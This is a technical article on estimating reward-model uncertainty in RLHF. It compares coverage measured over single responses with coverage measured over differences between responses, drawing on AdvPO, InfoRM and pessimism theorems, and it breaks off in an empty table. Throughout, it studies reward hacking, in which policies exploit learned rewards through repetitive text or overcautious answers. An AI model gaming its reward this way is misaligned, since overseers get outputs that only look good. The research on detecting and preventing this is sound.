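# Single responses or differences between responses: what to measure when estimating a reward model's uncertainty

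## What a preference label says about a reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be high when people would judge the response good. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model on their choices. They then train a language model, called the *policy*, to write responses that get high rewards.

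Reward models tend to make more mistakes on responses unlike the ones people compared. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate an uncertainty for each reward that is larger where there is less data. They disagree about what the data must contain before a reward counts as well supported. Some check whether the data contain responses similar to the new one. Others check whether the data contain similar differences between responses, because people only compared responses and never scored one on its own. Still others feed the prompt and one or both responses through a network together and base the uncertainty on the joint encoding.

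### From choices to rewards

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the participant preferred that answer. The label does not record how much better the second answer was, or whether the participant thought either answer was good.

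Developers accept this loss because comparing is easier than scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, observes that a rater who cannot decide whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may have no trouble picking the better of two. For InstructGPT, an influential early system, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of responses, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time.

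Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward, and that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

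Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one model of human judgement that leads to this formula, in which each annotator perceives the true reward plus a personal bias and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. The InstructGPT agreement rate of 73% can be converted to a reward gap by assuming that every pair has the same gap. Two people who each pick the better response with probability $p$ would then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 73% agreement puts $p$ near 0.84 and the gap near 1.6.

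Training looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, that means minimizing the average over the data of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

This is still the most common objective for reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It makes strong assumptions, including transitive preferences and a single scale of quality, which real data often violate, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that when the data violate the assumptions, minimizing the loss in the limit of infinite data gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to people's real ones, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair is compared. Pairs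 that are never compared have no weight, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolation.

### The prompt offset

The reward enters the loss only as a difference. Take any function $c$ of the prompt alone and add it to the reward:

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

Adding a *prompt offset* $c(x)$, which depends only on the prompt $x$, to the reward of every response leaves the loss unchanged. One reward model might give two answers the rewards 5 and 3, and another might give them −95 and −97; both fit the label equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) groups reward functions that differ only by a prompt offset into one equivalence class, and shows that all functions in a class produce the same preference probabilities. More data cannot distinguish between them, as long as both responses in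 every pair answer the same prompt.

Developers set the reward's zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by the contractors scored 0 on average. This shift adds the same constant to every score, so each prompt keeps whatever offset training gave it.

The reward of a single response includes an offset that comparisons cannot determine, so a measure of that reward's uncertainty must either include or exclude uncertainty about the offset.

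### The reward head is a logistic regression

Nobody fits a separate reward for every response, because there would be far too little data. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models that had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models by 2024. That is over 26,000 per model on average, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so there are $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, while estimating $N$ unrelated scores takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. The model therefore has to apply what it learned from similar responses, which requires a numerical description of each one.

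The description is the *embedding* (or feature vector) $\phi(x,y)$, the vector that the reward model computes for a prompt and response just before its final linear layer. Developers typically build a reward model by replacing the next-token output layer of a pretrained language model with a linear layer that has one output, called the *reward head*. Its weights $w$ turn the embedding into the reward, $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$. The embedding is long, with 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B, two open models from 2023.

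Now put the linear head into the difference that the loss depends on:

$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = w^\top\big[\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\big] = w^\top d.$$

The vector $d$ is the *difference vector* of the pair, the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's. Each pair contributes $-\log\sigma(w^\top d)$ to the loss, so the loss depends on the two embeddings only through their difference. This is ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers, with $d$ as its input. Sun and colleagues trace the reduction to work by Springall in 1973.

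The same thing happens during training. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that the loss gradient for a single pair has a size at the reward head equal to the prediction error times the length of the difference vector. A pair with nearly identical embeddings therefore barely changes the head, even when the model ranks the two responses wrongly. They regard this as a defect, since correct code and a copy with one fatal error often have similar embeddings, and they rescale the loss to compensate. The more basic consequence for coverage is that the head learns from two responses only along the direction in which their embeddings differ, however unusual the responses are.

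The formulas below treat the embedding as fixed, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) does to keep the mathematics tractable. This is a simplification, because training a real reward model usually changes the layers beneath the head too, so the embeddings change while the head learns.

### Overoptimization and pessimism

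Training pushes the policy away from the kinds of response that people compared, which makes errors in the reward matter more. *Overoptimization* means training a policy on a learned reward past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the learned reward keeps rising. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the divergence (a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved) and then declined.

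More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain in gold reward grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The largest dataset has 500 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but its $\sqrt{\log M}$ is only about 40% higher. The problem isn't limited to preference data. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it in a policy trained on scores from written grading rubrics. On medical questions, the policy's true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

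If the learned reward exceeds the true one by a constant, it ranks responses exactly as the true reward would, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that picking the best-scoring of $n$ samples then cannot cause a systematic decline. An offset that depends only on the prompt likewise does not change which response to that prompt is chosen. The harm comes from errors that differ between responses to the same prompt, because selecting for high reward also selects for responses whose reward is overestimated.

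Ouyang and colleagues guarded against overoptimization by penalizing the policy for moving away from its initial model. This penalty doesn't account for where the reward model is reliable. Liu and colleagues describe a more targeted remedy that replaces the reward $\hat r(x,y)$ with $\hat r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$, where $s$ is an uncertainty score and $\lambda$ controls how much uncertainty lowers the reward. A response then has to be in a region that the data cover to receive a high reward.

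*Pessimism* scores a policy by the lowest reward still consistent with the data. A rarely compared response can get a high fitted reward by chance, and a policy that maximizes fitted reward will sometimes choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons there are. The loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

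### The uncertainty width

Pessimism requires a figure for how far a reward could be off. Most of the methods in dispute get it from one formula. Take a list of vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ from the data, multiply each by its own transpose, add up the results, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix $I$ so that the sum has an inverse:

$$A = \lambda I + \sum_i v_i v_i^\top.$$

(This $\lambda$ is a small constant, unrelated to the caution setting above.) Then choose a *query vector* $q$, the vector whose coverage one wants to score. The *uncertainty width* is

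$$\sqrt{q^\top A^{-1} q}.$$

When the $v_i$ are difference vectors, $A$ is the *difference matrix*. When they are the embeddings of single responses, it is the *single-response matrix*.

The formula follows from pessimism in two steps. Zhu and colleagues first prove that, with high probability, the true reward head lies in an ellipsoid around the fitted head $\hat w$, defined by $(w-\hat w)^\top A\,(w-\hat w) \le f^2$. $A$ is the difference matrix, up to a scaling by the number of pairs, and the radius $f$ depends on the length of the embedding and the confidence level, among other constants. They then minimize $w^\top q$ over the ellipsoid, which gives $\hat w^\top q$ minus $f$ times the uncertainty width.

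A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the data consist of 100 copies of the vector $(0,1)$, which points straight up, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The plausible reward heads then form an ellipse in the plane. The ellipse is very flat because the data constrain the vertical weight tightly. It is also very wide, because the data do not constrain the horizontal weight at all and only the small $\lambda$ keeps the ellipse finite. For a query vector of length one, the uncertainty width is proportional to the shadow that the ellipse casts on the line along that vector. The width is 0.1 straight up and 10 sideways. A query with both parts, such as $(1,1)$, also has a width of about 10, because it includes the sideways uncertainty.

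Logistic regression gives a statistical reason to build the matrix from difference vectors. The information that one observation carries about the weights depends on its input, and here each input is a difference vector $d$. Liu and colleagues give the contribution of one pair as $p(1-p)\,dd^\top$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of the preference. The factor $p(1-p)$ is one quarter when $p$ is one half and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The difference matrix keeps $dd^\top$ and drops this factor. Building the matrix from other vectors requires a different justification, which defenders of single-response measures offer.

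The dispute involves two separate choices. The first is which vectors to build the matrix from. The policy-training method AdvPO uses single embeddings, while the theorems on dueling bandits (problems in which a learner finds out only which of two options won) use difference vectors. The second choice is which vector to score against the matrix. This can be the embedding of one response, or its difference from the embedding of a *reference response*, which is a response, or an average over responses, used as the baseline for measuring the reward.

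In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one prompt has two responses, with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, the upward arrow in the picture. If the data again hold 100 such pairs, the embedding $(1,1)$ has a width of about 10 under the difference matrix, because the first coordinate cancels in every comparison. Subtracting $(1,0)$ as the reference response reduces the width to 0.1. A matrix built from single embeddings gives $(1,1)$ a width of 0.1 without a reference response.

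## Measuring coverage over single responses

PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, uses a score for each response without comparing it to another answer to the same prompt. An uncertainty measure for single responses fits this training loop without a redesign, because the uncertainty of each response can be subtracted directly from its reward.

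Measuring coverage over single responses also takes little compute. Developers can build the single-response matrix and invert it once, before policy training starts. Each score then takes one matrix-vector product, which is about 17 million multiplications for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 400 times as much work on every token it reads. The main alternative in 2023 and 2024 was an *ensemble*, in which developers train several reward models from different random seeds and treat the variance of their rewards as the uncertainty. An ensemble requires keeping several reward models in memory during policy training.

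In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) give another reason to expect the low-compute measure to work. A reward model's embedding comes mostly from pretraining on a large amount of text, so it should describe unfamiliar responses reasonably well, while the reward head is trained only on the preference data. If the head is the weak part, a reward is doubtful when the response's embedding points in a direction that few training embeddings share. The paper cites experiments in which refitting only a network's last layer on a small dataset without a misleading correlation made the network much more robust to that correlation.

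Another argument for measuring coverage over single responses holds even if only differences carry information about the head. Suppose a policy has learned to write repetitive nonsense that scores well. Two such responses might differ in a familiar way, with one slightly longer than the other, so their difference would look well covered. But both would be far from anything people compared, in a region where the embedding itself may be meaningless. Only a check on the responses themselves would detect this.

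### AdvPO's matrix and theorem

Zhang and colleagues' method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), starts from a trained reward model and its preference pairs. The chosen and rejected embeddings of each pair enter the single-response matrix $A$ separately. The matrix therefore depends on which responses people saw, but not on how they were paired.

Their Theorem 3.1 then bounds the error of a single reward. With $r^*$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the learned one, the following holds with probability $1-\delta$:

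$$|r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)| \le b\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top A^{-1}\phi(x,y)} + \text{const}.$$

The square root is the uncertainty width of the response's embedding. The factor $b$ depends on the data and grows as $\delta$ shrinks.

The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its *neural tangent kernel* is positive definite. This matrix measures how similarly the network's outputs on each pair of inputs respond to a small change in the weights. An infinitely wide network behaves during training almost as if its output were linear in its weights. The true reward can then be written as a linear function of the embedding plus a bounded remainder, which becomes the constant. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to earlier work on language models that relied on a similar one and made useful predictions.

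The assumption is still strong, because the embedding barely moves during training in the infinite limit, whereas the paper's whole reward model is fine-tuned. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the constant, so a small width shows only that the head contributes little to the error, not that the error is small. Finally, the theorem bounds the error of an absolute reward, although the prompt offset leaves absolute rewards undetermined. This makes the proof's step from comparisons to this matrix suspect.

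In practice, Zhang and colleagues use the shape of the theorem's uncertainty region but not its probability statement, because they treat $b^2$ as a setting to tune. They try the values 1, 5, 10 and 15, and keep the one that gives the highest reward on validation prompts while stopping the average uncertainty from climbing late in training.

### Training against the worst plausible head

Zhang and colleagues also test a version that subtracts each response's width from its reward. AdvPO instead looks for a single reward head that, among those plausible given the data, is the least favourable to the policy as a whole.

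Because the reward is linear in the embedding, the policy's average reward is the head times the policy's average embedding. Let $g$ be that average embedding minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{(w-\hat w)^\top A(w-\hat w)\,\le\, b^2}\ w^\top g \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\hat w$ is the fitted head, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, with strength $\beta$.

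The inner problem is the same minimization over an ellipsoid that Zhu and colleagues solved, now with $g$ as the query vector. It lowers the policy's average advantage over the references by $b$ times the uncertainty width of $g$, and the head that does so is

$$w^{\text{worst}} = \hat w - \frac{b}{\sqrt{g^\top A^{-1}g}}\,A^{-1}g.$$

Training then proceeds as in ordinary PPO, except that $w^{\text{worst}}$ scores the responses, and the method recomputes it as the policy changes.

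Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than subtracting a width from every response. By the triangle inequality, the width of an average is never larger than the average of the widths. In an example with a two-coordinate embedding, $b$ is 1 and $A$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the data support the first coordinate well and the second hardly at all. The policy writes two responses equally often, and they differ from the reference by $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Each has a width of $\sqrt{9/100+1}$, about 1.04, so a per-sample penalty subtracts about 1.04 from each. Their average is $(3,0)$, which has a width of 0.3. AdvPO's worst head lowers the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, so each response's reward falls by 0.3.

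The example also shows a drawback of the lower pessimism. AdvPO penalizes neither response for its second coordinate, which the data barely support, because the two responses' second coordinates cancel in the average. The penalty takes effect only when the policy as a whole drifts. If the policy came to write $(3,1)$ every time, that response would lose 1.04, and $(3,-1)$ would gain about 0.87. AdvPO therefore guards against the policy moving in a poorly supported direction, but not against individual doubtful responses. The lemma shows only that the penalty is smaller, though Zhang and colleagues take it to show that their method improves the policy more. Whether a smaller penalty is better depends on how wrong the reward model is.

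The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, such as the chosen responses in the dataset or samples from the starting model. Expanding the objective shows that they add a term pulling the policy's average embedding towards the references' average, alongside the penalty on the policy's average embedding. Zhang and colleagues argue that this keeps the method from becoming too pessimistic, provided the references have a positive true reward on average. This condition is a problem because comparisons do not determine where zero reward is.

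Subtracting the references also changes what the method measures, because the query vector becomes a difference between two averages instead of an average of single embeddings. Whatever the policy's responses and the references have in common cancels before the matrix is applied. The final version of AdvPO therefore combines a matrix built from single responses with a query vector that is a difference.

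### AdvPO's experiments

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. Anthropic HH has 170,000 dialogues, each with a pair of responses, and was collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. TL;DR has pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

To see whether the width tracks real errors, they trained a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and used it to relabel the pairs. They then flipped 30% of the labels at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on the result. The proxies reached 69% accuracy on HH validation data and 76% on TL;DR. They trained the policy, also a 7B model, against the proxy for 1,500 steps without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, to make overoptimization as bad as possible.

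On both datasets, the width rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. An ensemble of three 3B models, chosen to match the size of one 7B model, did worse. On TL;DR, its variance did not rise steadily with the gap, and five 3B models did no better than three. A Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction) on the same embeddings matched the width on HH, but on TL;DR its variance rose between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward still agreed.

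This is decent evidence that the width can be used to detect trouble during a run, but weaker evidence that it can be used to identify which responses are overrated. As a policy drifts, its rewards get less accurate and its responses get less like the data, so almost any measure of drift would rise along with the gap. Zhang and colleagues also did not try the same formula with difference vectors in the matrix, which would have directly tested what to measure.

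The gold reward peaked and then fell under PPO, but it stayed high under AdvPO. The researchers then trained on the human labels and compared the finished policies on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three people voted if its verdicts conflicted or it called a tie. The table gives the percentages of prompts on which AdvPO won, tied and lost.

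| AdvPO against | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Per-sample penalty, same widths | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO wins every row, but the rows test different things. On TL;DR, it leads both plain PPO and its own version without references by 57 points. When PPO gets the same references, AdvPO's lead shrinks to 16 points, which is within the 95% margin of error of about 19 points for 100 prompts. Much of the TL;DR result therefore seems to come from the references rather than the uncertainty estimate. This is odd, because subtracting a reference's reward in plain PPO only shifts the rewards for each prompt by a constant, which can help only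 by making training less noisy. On HH, where the dataset's chosen responses vary more in quality, references made little difference, and AdvPO's 6-point lead is well within the margin of error.

The table also doesn't compare AdvPO without references to the per-sample penalty, which would test the claim about pessimism. The indirect evidence is mixed. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat the per-sample penalty by 37 points and its own reference-free version by 57, so the supposedly too pessimistic per-sample penalty appears to work better than reference-free AdvPO. On HH, reference-free AdvPO appears to work better.

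The per-sample version gives the clearest support for single-response widths because it uses no references. It beat PPO by 20 points on TL;DR and 6.5 on HH, and the three-model ensemble by 38 points on TL;DR and 8.5 on HH.

### Hacked responses as outliers

Another group of methods tests whether a response is an outlier in the reward model's internal space, without linking the test to the reward head. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, found that this works if one trains the reward model differently. Their model compresses each prompt and response into a random *latent vector*, which a small network then turns into a reward. The training loss combines the usual Bradley-Terry loss with an *information bottleneck*, which penalizes each latent vector's distribution for departing from a fixed Gaussian. Keeping any detail about the input increases this penalty, so the model should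 discard details that do not help predict preferences.

They trained policies and asked GPT-4 to mark the overoptimized responses, using a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, answers that miss the user's intent, and long stretches of repetitive text. In the latent space, most of the marked responses lay far from the starting model's responses. To track this separation during training, they grouped the policy's responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the starting model, and added up the distances weighted by cluster size. This index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high for a policy trained against a standard reward model, but it stayed low for one trained against InfoRM.

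The follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with the *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $s$ is the response's latent vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's latent vectors. This is an uncertainty width with a covariance for its matrix and a difference from an average response for its query vector. They subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training. They also use it as an alarm, by reporting what share of responses are so distant that under a Gaussian they would turn up less than 1% of the time.

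The pattern held for four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. On one of them, plain Euclidean distance and cosine distance were also tested, and they failed to separate the hacked responses. Used as a penalty, the distance did better than the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With Llama 2 7B, it won 57% of comparisons and lost 13% on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, and won 30% and lost 24% on harmlessness prompts.

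Both papers report that the method fails on ordinary reward models, where outliers are scattered and do not reliably mark hacked responses. This matters for the dispute because it means the score can't be applied to just any trained model. A plausible explanation is that information that raises or lowers both rewards in a pair equally doesn't reduce the Bradley-Terry part of InfoRM's loss but does increase the other part. The loss therefore favors discarding what the two responses share, which subtracting one embedding from the other does directly. An ordinary embedding keeps all of this shared information, so a response can be an outlier merely because its prompt is on an unusual topic.

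The detection results have two limitations. GPT-4's list covers only obvious failures, so a fluent but wrong answer that fooled the reward model might not count as hacked. The distance also doesn't directly measure how far the policy is from the preference data. In the 2025 experiments, the starting model had learned from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with chatbots, while the reward model learned from Anthropic's comparisons. A large distance means that the policy has moved away from its starting point, which is only a proxy for moving away from the responses people compared.

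### Later methods and a re-test

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave their reward model a head that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. They argued that the Bradley-Terry loss cannot train the standard deviation because its expected gradient is zero. This calculation is slightly off, because the loss is convex in the reward, so adding noise raises it on average and training would push the standard deviation towards zero. Their conclusion still holds, since the output would not reflect how uncertain people's preferences are. They instead trained on ratings of individual responses for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Single-response coverage is much better justified with such data, because people scored the responses one at a time.

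*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead generalizes the Bradley-Terry model to learn a distribution of rewards from comparisons. In its tests, the learned uncertainty revealed noise that the researchers had added to the training data. Two rival methods struggled to detect this noise.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward from a distribution over a response's reward. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the pessimistic reward is $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For an ensemble, their general formula approaches the average reward when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest reward when $\beta$ is very small. They recommend two ways to estimate the variance, one of which is a Bayesian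 treatment of the last layer that takes as much computation per response as AdvPO's width. Their theory starts from a separate distribution for each response, so it does not represent errors that all responses to a prompt share.

Many developers now train policies with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) still estimates uncertainty for each response, uses it to reweight the scores, and reports less reward hacking on three datasets. But the argument that a policy produces only one response at a time is somewhat weaker under GRPO, because each response can be compared with its group.

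Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) re-tested AdvPO in this newer setting in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their own method, SignCert-PO, needs no preference data. It gives less weight to a response when a small change in the reward head would move its reward across its group's average. The table shows each trained policy's win rate (%) against human-written answers, as judged by a separate gold model. Dr.GRPO is a common variant of GRPO with no protection against overoptimization. The ensemble has three reward models.

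| Task and model | Starting model | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

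AdvPO beat the ensemble in four of the six settings, which broadly agrees with the 2024 result. Compared with Dr.GRPO, its results ranged from 26 points better to nearly 9 points worse. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it did about as well as the starting model.

Ono and colleagues also dispute how lightweight AdvPO is. It took 45% longer per training step than Dr.GRPO with the 1B model and 53% longer with the 1.5B model, even though the matrix product takes little compute. Building the matrix requires the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they download someone else's reward model. They also prove that, for a spherical set of plausible heads, a single worst-case head corrects every response along the same direction, however reliable that response's ranking is.

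The most direct evidence against measuring familiarity comes from *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026). It examines policies trained with DPO, a method that fits a policy directly to preference pairs, while varying how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting model. The more tightly constrained policies wrote responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, by cosine distance, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about those responses. Ranking the settings by distance gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by disagreement. Responses can therefore look more typical of the data while their rewards become less certain. The result does not refute AdvPO's width, because cosine distance from a single centre is a crude measure, and Miao and colleagues had already found that it misses hacked responses that the Mahalanobis distance catches.

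## Measuring coverage over differences between responses

The case for difference vectors comes from the theory of dueling bandits. In an ordinary *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees its reward. In the dueling version, which Yue and Joachims applied to search engines in 2009, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. It tries to minimize its *regret*, the gap between the best option's reward and the average reward of the two picked, added up over all rounds.

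If an option duels itself, the outcome is a coin flip however good the option is, so the learner learns nothing from 1,000 such duels. Each has a difference vector of zero and leaves the difference matrix unchanged. But the same duels add 2,000 appearances of the option to the single-response matrix. If the option's embedding has length one, its width falls to about 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the learner knows its reward precisely. Duels between two near-copies have almost the same effect.

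Recent dueling-bandit theory therefore defines uncertainty for pairs of options. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) define a pair's uncertainty as the largest amount by which the reward gap between its two options differs across reward functions that still fit the data. An option paired with itself therefore has zero uncertainty. Their algorithm picks the pair with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards and this uncertainty, which favors options that are both good and worth comparing. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest collecting labels by asking people about the pair whose difference vector has the largest width.

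### The error of the fitted head

Zhu and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 bounds the error of the reward head that ordinary training finds. Let $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$, where $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the difference vectors of the $n$ pairs. This is the difference matrix divided by $n$, without the multiple of the identity. Let $\|u\|_M$ stand for $\sqrt{u^\top M u}$. For any $\lambda > 0$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

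$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; f, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the fitted head, $w^*$ is the true one, $m$ is the length of the embedding, $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the head, and $C$ is a constant. The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all possible reward gaps.

The left side has a simple meaning. Leaving out the $\lambda$ part, its square is

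$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\hat w^\top d_i - w^{*\top} d_i\big)^2,$$

the mean squared error of the predicted reward gaps over the pairs that people compared. The lemma therefore promises accurate gaps on pairs like those in the data. It makes no promise about the reward of any single response.

The proof uses two properties of the loss, both of which involve only difference vectors. Around the true head, the loss curves upward at least in proportion to $\gamma$ times the squared error above, so a head that gets many gaps wrong fits noticeably worse. Label noise can also distort the fit, but it acts only along the difference vectors, because the slope of the loss at the true head is an average of those vectors with random weights of mean zero. In a direction orthogonal to every difference vector, only the assumed limit $B$ bounds the error. The proof avoids the suspect step in AdvPO's theorem,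 which goes from comparisons to a matrix of single embeddings.

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for rankings that are split into pairs, as in InstructGPT, with $\Sigma$ averaged over all the pairs in every ranking. Fitting each whole ranking at once is more accurate in the limit of a large dataset, and in their simulations the advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

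### Pessimism with a subtracted vector

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm scores each policy by the worst head in the ellipsoid that the lemma defines. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average embedding of the responses that policy $\pi$ writes, and let $v$ be any fixed vector. The score is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat w^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest score. The norm in the penalty is the uncertainty width of $\bar\phi_\pi - v$, up to a scaling by $n$. Subtracting $v$ lowers every policy's true value by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best. It can change the penalty a great deal, because the comparisons may cover $\bar\phi_\pi - v$ well and $\bar\phi_\pi$ hardly at all.

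Theorem 3.2 bounds how much true reward the chosen policy loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$2f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

This norm is the coverage term. Suppose the best policy differs from $v$ by a vector of length one, and only 1% of the comparisons have a difference vector along that direction, also of length one. The coverage term is then about 10, and it would take 100 times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee as for a direction that every comparison covers.

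The bound involves the best policy but not the chosen one. When the ellipsoid contains the true head, the pessimistic score never overrates a policy. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest score, so the chosen policy scores at least as high as the best one. The loss therefore cannot exceed the amount by which the score underrates the best policy. The data only need to cover how the best policy differs from $v$. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the algorithm does nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well.

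### When nobody has compared the best response

Theorem 3.9 is the earlier result that choosing the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average at every sample size. Its proof uses one prompt with four responses, here called A, B, C and D, and a true head of $(-1, 0.1, 0.9)$. People compare A with B in $n-1$ of the $n$ pairs and B with C in the other. They never compare D, the best response. The table gives the widths for $n = 1000$ and a negligible $\lambda$.

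| Response | Embedding | True reward | Times compared | Width, difference matrix | Width, single-response matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
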